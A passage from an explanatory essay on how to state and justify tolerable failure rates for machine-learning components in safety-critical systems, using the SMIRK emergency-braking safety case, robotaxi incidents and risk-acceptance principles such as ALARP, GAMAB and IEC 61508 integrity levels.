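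In Burton's fraction, the assumptions and the domain both determine which inputs count, but the domain also determines how often each input occurs. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) treats use outside the intended scope as a limitation that developers must include in the quantitative argument, along with the quality of the test data.

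In *Can you trust your ML metrics*, Herd and Burton (2024) found through experiments that single figures for common machine learning metrics tended to overestimate a model's performance. A developer who reports only the test score, without a bound and a confidence level, is therefore likely to overstate the model's performance.

The domain can change, so the claim is valid only for a limited period. This is easy to forget because software doesn't wear out. Pai treats the probability of a miss as constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable, and ties it to the period for which developers expect that stability. Picardi and colleagues add separate claims about monitoring the model in use and managing its updates, since evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next.

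### Why the unit matters

A car that passes ten stop signs a day passes 3,650 a year. If it detects 99.8% of them, it misses about seven a year, and a fleet of 100,000 such cars misses about 2,000 a day. If the 99.8% referred to days without a miss, one car would miss signs on only about three days in four years. If it referred to frames, the number of missed signs would also depend on how the missed frames were spread among the signs.

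*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) lists safety limits per use, per hour, per flight hour and per year, and points out that an image classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is unusable in a car that can tolerate only one failure in 10⁹. The units can make the gap much larger. At 30 images a second, a camera produces 108,000 images an hour, so one failure in 10⁸ images is one failure in about 930 hours, or roughly 10⁻³ per hour. ISO 26262's limit on random hardware failures at ASIL D is 10⁻⁸ per hour. A failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per image looks like the same figure but is about 100,000 times higher. (Many single-image failures would do no harm, so this compares units and not risks.)

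To convert an hourly limit into a limit per demand, developers need to know how often the rest of the system relies on the component. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) includes this demand rate in its formula for a component's acceptable failure probability. With an hourly limit of 10⁻⁷ and ten demands an hour, for example, the component may fail on at most one demand in 100 million.

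Pai works through a longer conversion for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network checks 12 successive images for the sign, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows this part of the system to fail with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Since an aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. He labels the result "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others, but it is in effect a limit per sign, because he divided by the number of signs.

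The software fails to confirm a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. If the network misses one image in ten and the misses are independent, the probability of this is:

$$\sum_{k=7}^{12} \binom{12}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{12-k} \approx 0.00005$$

That is well below the limit of 0.0002, which the system would reach at a miss rate of about 12.4% per image. Pai therefore requires the network to miss no more than 10% of images. On these assumptions, a network that misses one image in ten gives a system that misses only one sign in 20,000. This result depends mostly on the assumption that misses are independent, which is doubtful.

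### The requirements for SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system, with numerical requirements and test results. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. When radar data indicate a collision within four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data, so that SMIRK doesn't brake for objects such as traffic cones.

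The developers kept the domain as simple as they could. SMIRK drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The table gives five of the six performance requirements, with the combined results of both networks on images held out of training. The sixth requires SMIRK to process at least ten images a second.

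| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians within 80 m | at least 93% | 94.4% |
| Miss pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as worded, 3% in the results | 2.3% |
| Error in a pedestrian's position within 80 m | at most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst |

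The independent testers concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but the fourth requirement appears in two versions. In the requirement itself, 99% of sequences must contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may contain more. In the results, the limit is 3%. The measured share was 2.3%, which is within the 3% limit but above the 1% limit.

The first result, 94.4%, is a share of all images, including some with no pedestrian. But SMIRK found the pedestrian in 98% of the images that contained one.

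The requirements have five of the seven parts of a complete claim (a guarantee, assumptions, a carefully defined domain, units and bounds), but lack a confidence level and a period of validity. The test images also do not reflect how often each situation occurs on rural roads, because the developers varied the pedestrian's speed, angle and distance in regular steps. This is a sensible way to cover the domain, but it gives a failure rate over their grid of scenarios, and the rate on a road could be higher or lower.

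SMIRK can also meet its guarantee and still hit someone. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, it detected the person in the first possible frame and braked every time, but two scenarios ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. SMIRK still met its top-level requirement, which is to start braking when a collision is imminent.

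### Groups that disappear in the average

If a system always fails for 1% of the people it meets and never fails for the others, its success rate is 99%. It satisfies Burton's second condition with an *AC* of 0.99, since the condition limits only the total probability of failure, not how the failures are distributed.

The SMIRK results contain a milder case. The test set used three simulated figures, a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. On its own, the pedestrian network missed the woman in 74 images and the construction worker in 54, out of about 67,600 images each. With the anomaly detector switched on, SMIRK missed the woman in 87 images (0.13%) and the construction worker in 2,600 (3.8%), a thirtyfold difference. His work clothes are a likely cause, because the detector rejects images unlike the training data, which included no construction worker.

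Almost all of SMIRK's misses of the construction worker happened at close range. Subtracting the other two figures' misses from the total puts his miss rate within 50 metres at between 8% and 9%, above the limit of 7%. The requirement was still met because the average over all three figures was 3.2%. Borg and colleagues looked more closely at the children, who had the most misses overall, but not at the construction worker. Nearly all the misses of children occurred beyond 80 metres, outside the required range, and SMIRK missed only 0.81% of children within 50 metres.

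Developers can fix this by setting the bound for each group separately. In Burton's notation, they add "the input belongs to this group" to the assumptions and require the fraction to reach *AC* for every group. Burton also mentions requiring errors to be equally distributed across classes of input. On its own, that requirement is weaker, because developers could meet it by making the system worse for the better-served groups.

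Separate bounds for each group cover only the groups that somebody thought to list, and each group needs enough test data of its own. SMIRK's testers analysed pedestrians at the edge of the image separately and found that the system missed them in 22% of cases. Only about 1,000 of more than 200,000 images showed such pedestrians, so this high miss rate barely changed the average.

### Errors that come in runs

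Suppose a detector misses 5% of frames, and the car fails to brake if the detector misses three particular frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that the car fails to brake is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. If a miss always persists through all three frames, the probability is 0.05, or one in 20, which is 400 times as high for the same accuracy per frame.

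In practice, errors tend to persist from one moment to the next, as with the sign half hidden behind a branch. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes detections at nearby moments as highly correlated and the usual assumption of independence as unrealistic. According to *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), a system that overestimates the distance to an object at one moment will probably overestimate it at the next.

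Within 80 metres, SMIRK missed the pedestrian in about 2% of images. If the misses had been independent, about 0.37% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more, but the measured share was 2.3%, about six times as high. Part of the excess comes from SMIRK's design, because once its anomaly detector rejects an object, the system keeps treating that object as an anomaly. But the misses also clustered without the anomaly detector. The pedestrian network alone had two or more misses in 0.13% of sequences, about 70 times what independence would predict.

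The same problem could be serious for Pai's aircraft. If the 12 images of a sign are either all hits or all misses, a miss rate of 10% per image means the system misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says he assumes independence only to write the requirements, which developers must then verify on realistic, correlated data. This works if they verify the limit per sign directly. If they verify only the limit per image, they may approve a network that misses far too many signs.

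A claim about frames therefore also needs a requirement about sequences of frames. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car turning left across oncoming traffic. If the car misjudges another vehicle's position in several frames, it may also misjudge that vehicle's speed and pull out in front of it. The paper's safety case sets a bound on each such pattern of errors and links that bound to the error rates in single frames with an explicit formula, which may differ between driving conditions.

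A simpler fix is to limit the number of successive errors, which Burton lists among the possible guarantees. SMIRK's fourth requirement similarly limits the share of bad sequences, but this is again an average. A system could stay within 3% by missing three pedestrians in every 100 the entire time they were in view. To rule this out, developers can make the whole encounter the unit of exposure. The input *i* in the contract is then the full series of images from one approach to one pedestrian, and the guarantee is that the system detects the person in time to brake.

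### Errors of unequal severity

Burton's condition treats every failure of the guarantee alike, so any difference in severity has to be written into the guarantee itself. For example, one detector might make two errors in 1,000 pedestrians, both placing a pedestrian slightly too far to the left, while another makes only one error in 1,000 but misses a child. The second has the higher success rate, 99.9% against 99.8%, but most people would consider the first safer.

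*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) singles out cases where the system fails to detect an object, because the car may then hit it at full speed. It also suggests counting an extremely large measurement error as a failure to detect. Smaller errors can have a separate, looser limit.

SMIRK is allowed to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but to make false detections in only 0.1% of images. Its developers rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but noted that the driver can still brake. They rated unnecessary emergency braking as slightly less severe, but the driver has no chance to counteract it.

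The pedestrian network alone made 330 false detections within 80 metres, which exceeded the limit. The anomaly detector cut these to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, about nine additional misses for each false detection removed. Only about half of the original 330 were pyramids, for which braking would have been wrong. The others were mostly children whose outlines the network had drawn inaccurately, and the car should have braked for them. Borg and colleagues counted both as false detections because they judged each detection by how well its outline matched the pedestrian's.

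Aviation regulators set the limit directly from the severity of a failure's effects. The guidance that Pai cites allows a failure with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, up to once in 1,000 flight hours, and sets lower limits for more serious effects. Road vehicles need an intermediate step, because a missed object causes harm only if it matters to the car at that moment. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates how often potentially dangerous traffic situations arise at different speeds, and uses this to calculate how many severe perception errors a car can make before it does worse than human drivers. For the stop-sign detector, developers could set a strict limit on signs it misses completely and a looser one on signs it reports late but still in time for hard braking. Phantom signs would need a separate limit, stricter on a motorway than in a car park.

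## Why some residual risk is accepted

SMIRK runs only in a simulator, but its developers still had to limit how many pedestrians it could miss, and they chose 7% of those within 50 metres. The makers of a real car would also have to choose a limit above zero, and pedestrians could reasonably ask why that should be allowed.

The German government appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, whose members included lawyers, philosophers, an auxiliary bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its 20 rules set the goal of reducing harm until there is none (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). The state may license automated cars before then, but only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers do. Under the rules, if the cars meet that condition, risks that technology can't avoid are no reason to keep them off the road.

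The usual argument for accepting some risk has four premises:

- Nobody can write a specification that covers every situation the system will meet.
- No finite set of tests can rule out every failure.
- Some errors come from noise and ambiguity, which more training can't remove.
- Withholding the system leaves people facing the risks they face already.

Only the last of these bears on whether the risk is worth taking.

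### Open environments and finite tests

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. The gap arises partly because the environment is too complicated to describe and keeps changing, and partly because the system is given decisions that used to depend on human judgement. For example, traffic law may forbid a car to cross a solid centre line, but when an obstacle blocks the lane, other drivers expect the car to go round it. If the designer forbids crossing the line, the car stops and another driver may run into the back of it, but if the designer allows crossing "when necessary", someone has to define "necessary".

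Machine learning lets developers avoid writing explicit rules, but they then have to show that the model learned what they intended. Testing can't settle this completely, because some cases will always go untested.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) warns that hazards may be heavy-tailed, meaning that there are a great many and each is very rare. Developers could find and fix hazards one by one if there were only a few, but this makes little progress when there are so many. Suppose a car faces 10,000 different hazards, each of which arises once in 100 million kilometres. The car will meet one of them every 10,000 kilometres on average. If its developers discovered and fixed one every day for a year, they would remove less than 4% of the total.

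Some of the incidents that Koopman and Widen describe would have been hard to list in advance. One robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into the bus. Another drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete.

### Errors that training can't remove

A radar pulse doesn't always produce an echo, every sensor has a limited range, and parked vans can hide children. Even a good signal can fit more than one answer. For example, a certain blurred patch in a camera image at dusk might be a post nine times out of ten and a pedestrian the tenth time. A model that receives only the patch can't tell which it is. If its developers trained it purely for accuracy, it will answer "post" every time and miss every pedestrian who looks like that.

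For any classifier, the lowest achievable error rate is:

$$E^{*} = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\Bigl(1 - \max_{y} P(y \mid x)\Bigr)$$

Here *x* is an input, *P*(*x*) is the probability of meeting it, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is its correct label. Statisticians call *E*\* the Bayes error. If 1% of inputs are as ambiguous as the blurred patch and the rest are clear, the Bayes error is 0.1%, and no amount of training will produce a model that averages fewer than one error per 1,000 inputs.

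This floor applies to a particular set of sensors. A heat-sensing camera might lower it by easily distinguishing the pedestrian from the post. The floor also counts missed pedestrians and false alarms together. A model that always answers "pedestrian" for the blurred patch misses nobody, but the car brakes for a post nine times out of ten.

Developers also can't assume that every persistent error is caused by information missing from the input. Burton and colleagues describe a network that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a person can't see any difference between the frames. If a person can recognise the pedestrian, the information is in the image and a better model could use it.

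### The cost of waiting

The first three premises explain why a system will probably fail sometimes, but they are equally a reason not to build it. The reason for releasing it anyway is that people are already being harmed without it. The German commission says introducing automated driving may even be an ethical duty if it can prevent harm.

Burton and colleagues give the example of AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give intensive-care patients with sepsis. Roughly 20% of these patients die within 90 days. Designers can lower the risk of bad advice by restricting what the system does, but they may then lose some of the lives it could have saved. They can't easily find out how many, because a proper test means following the advice, which might harm patients.

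That uncertainty is also the main weakness of the premise. Releasing a system exposes patients or pedestrians to real risk in return for a predicted number of lives saved. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". Koopman (2024) similarly objects that self-driving car companies impose risk now for safety they hope to achieve later.

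Whether a residual risk is acceptable also depends on what people would do without the system. Koopman and Widen point out that human-driven cars are far more dangerous than public transport. A robotaxi as safe as a human driver therefore increases deaths if its passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

Developers can also limit the release by restricting the car to slow roads or good weather, or by keeping a safety driver in it while they collect evidence. The premise supports releasing a system only if there is good evidence that doing so causes less harm than the alternatives, including a more limited release.

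### Three claims about zero

When developers say that zero risk is impossible, they may mean that nobody can prove it, that nobody can achieve it, or that achieving it would cost too much. These claims support different conclusions.

Developers can't prove that a system has zero risk of failure, because specifications are incomplete and tests are finite. A detector might never miss a sign in all its years of use, but its developers still couldn't have shown that beforehand. They should therefore claim a bound on its failure rate, with a confidence level, rather than claim that it never fails. They should still fix any fault they know about.

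The claim that zero failures can't be achieved is about the system itself, and it holds only for a particular task and level of technology. A car that is never driven causes no crashes. If failures are unavoidable on city streets at 50 km/h, developers can accept some failures, or they can slow the car down, limit where it drives or abandon the project. The claim may also stop being true as technology improves. The German commission considered complete prevention impossible only with the technology and traffic of its time, and did not rule out that cars might one day never be involved in accidents.

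"Zero isn't worth its cost" is a value judgement, and it is the only one of the three that can justify releasing a system that its developers could have made safer. Cars that never exceeded walking pace would kill very few people, but hardly anyone would want to use them. Burton and colleagues describe a comparable test in English negligence law. A claim against a manufacturer fails if there is genuine demand for the product, the manufacturer has made it as safe as it can at reasonable cost, and the danger isn't significantly out of proportion to the social benefits. (ALARP, the principle of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", makes a similar comparison when engineers set a limit.)

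Confusing these three reasons makes a bad result too easy to defend. For example, the fact that no detector is perfect doesn't justify SMIRK's high miss rate for the construction worker, because the developers might have removed most of those misses by adding some construction workers to the training images. To justify leaving the misses in, they would have to argue that this change isn't worth making.

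Any argument for accepting residual risk has to weigh harm to some people against benefits to others. *The Threshold Problem* (Freese, 2026) makes this point about risk thresholds for AI models, arguing that a risk can be described in numbers, but deciding what risk other people must live with is political.

### What a proof can guarantee

Engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program has some property for every input it could receive, including inputs that nobody has tested. If they could do this for a whole car, they would not need a statistical target.

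It works best for small, conventional programs, so one approach is to put such a program in charge of a learned one. In an invented example, a monitor sits between a car's learned driving software and its brakes. It allows the car to travel at speed *v* only if:

$$v\tau + \frac{v^{2}}{2b} \leq d$$

The left side is the distance the car needs to stop, where *τ* is the delay before the brakes act and *b* is the deceleration they produce. On the right, *d* is the clear distance ahead, as measured by the sensors. At 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs about 23 metres. If the distance ahead is about to fall below that, the monitor brakes, overriding the learned software if necessary.

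Engineers could prove that this monitor always brakes in time to avoid a stationary obstacle. This is a strict safety contract of the kind Burton wrote down, which permits no failures. But the proof assumes that the sensors never overestimate the clear distance, that the brakes always deliver 6 m/s², and that nothing moves into the gap. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the car needs about 40 metres to stop. With 25 metres clear, the monitor would let the car continue at full speed, and the car could hit an obstacle even though the program behaved exactly as proved.

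If the proof is correct, the car can hit a stationary obstacle only when at least one assumption is false. The probability of such a collision is therefore no higher than the probability that an assumption fails, which the developers have to measure. If a learned detector supplies *d*, they still have to measure how often it misses obstacles.

The monitor may also fail to detect that its assumptions have stopped holding. Koopman and Widen describe a model trained on images with too few people in yellow clothing. It might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, and the car would then detect no problem.

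Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, for example that changing a particular image by less than a set amount won't alter the network's answer. Such a proof covers only that image and its close neighbours, and it doesn't show that the original answer was right. Nobody can define "recognises every pedestrian" precisely enough to prove that a network does it.

A proof that a car never hits anything would not prove that it is safe, because the car could avoid collisions by stopping whenever it is unsure and then block a fire engine. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Koopman and Widen note that none of these incidents definitely led to anyone being harmed, but the incidents delayed responders and took up their attention.

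Proofs still reduce the problem. If the assumptions hold, the monitor keeps the vehicle from driving into a stationary obstacle however badly the learned software plans, so developers can concentrate on testing the assumptions. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* similarly judges measures that operate while the system is running by how well they stop the model's remaining errors from violating a safety goal. Where the assumptions are easy to guarantee, developers should aim for "always". If a few lines of code can ensure that the software never requests a steering angle above some limit, it makes little sense to accept one violation in 500.

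### Who bears the remaining risk

A system can reduce total harm while making some people less safe. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. In a country where 1,000 people die on the roads each year, 150 of them pedestrians, the total would fall to 500 people, 300 of them pedestrians. Many of those pedestrians might never ride in an automated car.

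Harm can also shift in less obvious ways. *Ethics and the Safety of Autonomous Systems* discusses an automated car that drives closer to a small car in the next lane than it would to a truck. A human driver might do the same, but this makes the automated car's passengers safer by increasing the risk to the people in the small car.

Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district is also one of the busiest in the country for emergency services, which gives robotaxis more chances to get in the way, so the pattern isn't conclusive evidence of unfair treatment. But a citywide average would hide it whatever its cause.

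The German commission answers the fairness objection by arguing that a rule can be in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. It compares automated driving with vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk beforehand even though a few people suffer side effects. It therefore thinks programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduces every road user's risk equally. Taken literally, that condition is very strict, since few safety measures help everyone by exactly the same amount. A weaker condition, that nobody's risk goes up, would preserve most of the reasoning, and the technology that doubles pedestrian deaths would still fail it.

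Another reply, from Porter and colleagues, allows some people's risk to rise if they get enough in return. They call a system ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. No group may bear only risk, and a group that gets very little benefit must receive more or be compensated. In their robotaxi example, this applies to pedestrians and to human taxi drivers who may lose their jobs. Porter and colleagues assume that developers who can't arrange this shouldn't deploy the system. They want the affected groups or their representatives to take part in the decision, and warn that participants with more money and influence could dominate it.

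Compensation isn't guaranteed either. Under ordinary English law, if a taxi driver carelessly injures someone, the driver's employer usually has to pay. Burton and colleagues explain that this rule doesn't cover an automated taxi, because software isn't a legal person and can't commit a legal wrong. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the victim has to prove that the operator or manufacturer was at fault, or that the product was defective, and bears the loss if the claim fails. Proving either is difficult when even experts can't fully explain the system.

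This does not require a target of zero risk, but it is another reason to set separate limits for each group, particularly groups that gain little from the system. Developers also need a way to compensate people the system injures.

### A good average and a negligent act

A driver who runs a red light and hits someone can't use thirty accident-free years as a defence. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, think the same should apply to an automated car, so they reject "safer than a human driver" as the only test.

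One of Koopman and Widen's examples is a driving system that its manufacturer programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which led to a recall in the US. They suppose that a study found this reduced rear-end collisions and made the roads safer overall. The manufacturer would still have deliberately designed the system to break the law, and could be liable for negligence if it hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect. They add that the US road safety regulator looks for specific defects behind a pattern of accidents, and has not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces risk overall.

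In a more serious case, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The company presented this as an unforeseeable freak event. Koopman and Widen call it highly problematic to move a vehicle without first locating the person it has just hit. That criticism would still apply if the overall accident rate were low.

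The best argument for accepting some residual risk is that negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection. A manufacturer can take reasonable care and still sell a product that sometimes kills. The German commission compares automated driving with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect of it to minimise the risk.

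A tolerated failure rate can cover errors that remain after reasonable care, such as a detector missing a half-hidden pedestrian. It can't cover known defects that the developers could reasonably have fixed, or behaviour that they chose, such as a car rolling through stop signs because they programmed it to.

In the hypothetical study, the ban on rolling stops causes additional collisions. Koopman and Widen accept that legal and ethical constraints may reduce overall safety. If the evidence for rolling stops were good, lawmakers could change the rule for everyone, which would be better than letting each manufacturer decide which laws its cars should obey.

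Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, with a limit on total risk as only one of them. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly treats avoiding an increase in net harm as the minimum requirement. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions the stricter goal of zero accidents for which the automated car is at fault. This goal still allows for some accidents, because other people can cause them too. The goal makes sense, but developers couldn't prove in advance that they would achieve it.

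### Permission to stop improving

Suppose a detector is allowed to fail at most once in 500 cases, and tests show that it fails about once in 600. Because it meets the limit, managers may move its developers to another project, even if another month's work would halve the failure rate. Over time, the highest failure rate that people would tolerate may become the normal one.

In principle, the duty to reduce risk continues after a system meets its limit. The German commission's rules oblige manufacturers and operators to keep optimising their systems, including those already delivered, wherever technically possible and reasonable. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to measure safety performance in operation and use the results to find and reduce risks. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) recommends that developers record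 known deficiencies and keep the assurance case up to date throughout the system's life, so that it doesn't become a box-ticking exercise.

Changing a system can make it worse, and *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that a single software update could undo a good safety record. Developers may therefore have good reason to keep a well-tested version for a while, though an outsider may find it hard to tell this apart from complacency.

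The objection is strongest where nobody enforces the duty to improve. Once a developer has met a fixed limit, the limit gives it no further incentive to improve. The incentive has to come from elsewhere, such as liability for defects the developer could reasonably have fixed, or a regulator that tightens the limit as better systems become available.

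## How a tolerable failure rate is set

Safety engineers have a few established principles for choosing a limit on a system's failure rate, most of which they developed for railways and industrial plants before self-driving cars existed. One compares a new system with the risks people already run from technology in general. Others compare it with the system or human driver it would replace. The last weighs the cost of each further safety measure against the risk it would remove. These principles can give limits that differ by a factor of ten or more for the same car, so a developer who quotes a limit also has to say where it came from.

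### Minimum endogenous mortality

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes a principle called minimum endogenous mortality (MEM). Endogenous mortality here means the rate at which people die from technology, for example in traffic, at work or while using tools at home. It excludes deaths from illness and congenital conditions. The rate varies with age and is lowest for children between 5 and 15. The standard puts this minimum at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or one in 5,000.

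A new system must not add noticeably to that rate. To turn "noticeably" into a number, engineers assume that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems at once and give each an equal share:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{-4}}{20} = 10^{-5} \text{ deaths per person per year}$$

If the tolerable risk from an automated car is 10⁻⁵ per year, the limit for someone who spends 300 hours a year in one is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

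Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) is attractive because its limit doesn't depend on how dangerous existing cars are. The limit also applies to each exposed person separately, so a developer can't meet it by making passengers much safer and pedestrians a little less safe.

Both numbers in the fraction are open to question. In rich countries today, fewer than two in 10,000 children of that age die each year from all causes, including illness, so a new calculation would give a lower baseline. The figure of 20 systems is a convention, and nobody has shown that a car should get the same share as a lift.

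A bigger problem is that MEM doesn't account for what people would do without the new system. About 20,000 people die on the EU's roads each year, or roughly 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ per inhabitant, which is more than four times the MEM limit. Automated cars that replaced every human driver and halved the deaths would still exceed the limit.

### Comparison with existing systems and human drivers

French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), under which a new transport system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. To set a limit, engineers choose a reference system and calculate its accident rate. If an older metro line has had two passenger deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, its driverless replacement may not exceed that rate.

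The word "overall" means that a driverless metro may have more accidents of one type, say at the platform doors, if it has correspondingly fewer of another. Because each new system has to match the previous one, the limit can get stricter over time but shouldn't get looser.

GAMAB works only if there is a suitable reference system with a long enough record. Two deaths are too few to give a precise rate, because a line with a true average anywhere between about 0.24 and 7.2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres could plausibly have recorded two. The resulting limit is therefore uncertain by a factor of 30. Many learned functions have no reference system, since developers tend to use machine learning for tasks that no earlier machine could do. For these functions, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* allows human performance as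 the reference.

The usual principle in automated driving is positive risk balance, which compares the vehicle with human drivers. ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report, links this principle to the expectation that automated vehicles will crash less on average than human drivers do. The German ethics commission set a similar condition for licensing such cars. Developers estimate how often human drivers cause a certain kind of harm in the conditions where the car will operate, then require the car to cause it less often.

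This usually gives a looser limit than MEM, because driving is one of the more dangerous things people do. The limit also depends heavily on which drivers the developers compare the car with. Suppose that drunk, speeding and distracted drivers account for 10% of driving hours but 50% of deaths. The other drivers then account for 50% of deaths in 90% of the hours, so their death rate is 56% of the average. A car slightly safer than the average driver would be considerably more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver who doesn't speed.

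Developers also have to decide how much better than a human driver the car must be. A 1% improvement would count as better, but no one could detect it in accident statistics. Some developers therefore add a margin, such as requiring half the human rate, but the principle provides no reason to choose a half over a tenth.

### As low as reasonably practicable

English law has long required employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call the resulting level of risk ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a developer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

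A hypothetical car with a fatality rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, driven 300 hours a year for 15 years, can be expected to cause 0.00045 deaths over its life. A second camera would prevent a fifth of these, or 0.00009 deaths per car. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, which is close to the figure UK officials use for roads, the camera is worth £180. If it costs £300, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP the manufacturer would probably have to fit it, because a cost of 1.7 times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion.

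The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sets no fixed multiple at which disproportion becomes gross. It does expect developers to accept a higher multiple when the risk is higher. It also places ALARP between two boundaries, which it expresses as an individual's yearly risk of death:

| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Above this, HSE normally considers the risk unacceptable whatever the benefit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
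| Below this, HSE considers the risk broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE sets the upper boundary ten times lower for the public than for workers, because workers are paid for the activity that puts them at risk, while members of the public have the risk imposed on them. The lower boundary is tiny compared with the background risk of dying, which HSE puts at about 1 in 100 per year averaged over a lifetime. These figures are guidelines, and the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies below the lower boundary.

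ALARP addresses the complaint that developers can stop improving once they meet a fixed limit. If a cheap new sensor becomes available, developers may be unable to justify leaving it out, even for a car that already meets its numerical limit.

Without an upper limit on risk, ALARP can justify almost any failure rate, because a developer with poor technology could take every affordable measure and still have a dangerous product. For example, a sign recogniser that gets one stop sign in 200 wrong would satisfy ALARP if nobody could improve it at reasonable cost, but a car that relied on it alone would regularly drive through junctions where it should have stopped.

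The cost comparison is also difficult for machine learning. In the camera example, the manufacturer knew the camera would prevent a fifth of the deaths, but nobody can say with similar confidence how many deaths another 100,000 training images would prevent.

### The failure ranges of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 doesn't set a tolerable level of risk, so engineers who use it take a limit from one of the principles above, compare it with the risk before protection, and calculate how reliable the protection has to be. For example, if a chemical reactor overheats once every ten years and its owners will tolerate at most one explosion in 20,000 years, the emergency shutdown may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

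The standard sorts such figures into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with separate ranges for functions that are needed rarely and functions that are needed often:

| Level | Needed at most once a year: probability of failure per demand | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
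| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The shutdown needs SIL 3, which then determines how rigorously its developers must work.

It is easy to use the wrong column. Suppose a car drives 300 hours a year and needs its emergency brake once every ten hours, and the brake fails one time in 1,000. The car needs the brake about 30 times a year, so the hourly column applies. The brake fails 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴ times per hour, ten times too often even for SIL 1. The column for rare demands would wrongly place it at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

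As with ISO 26262, engineers check these ranges only for random hardware failures, so a learned model wouldn't earn a SIL by staying within one of them. A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a model's mistakes may still be sensible, but a developer who takes it from the table needs to justify it separately, because the standard doesn't use the number for that purpose.

### Arguing a fixed limit and ALARP side by side

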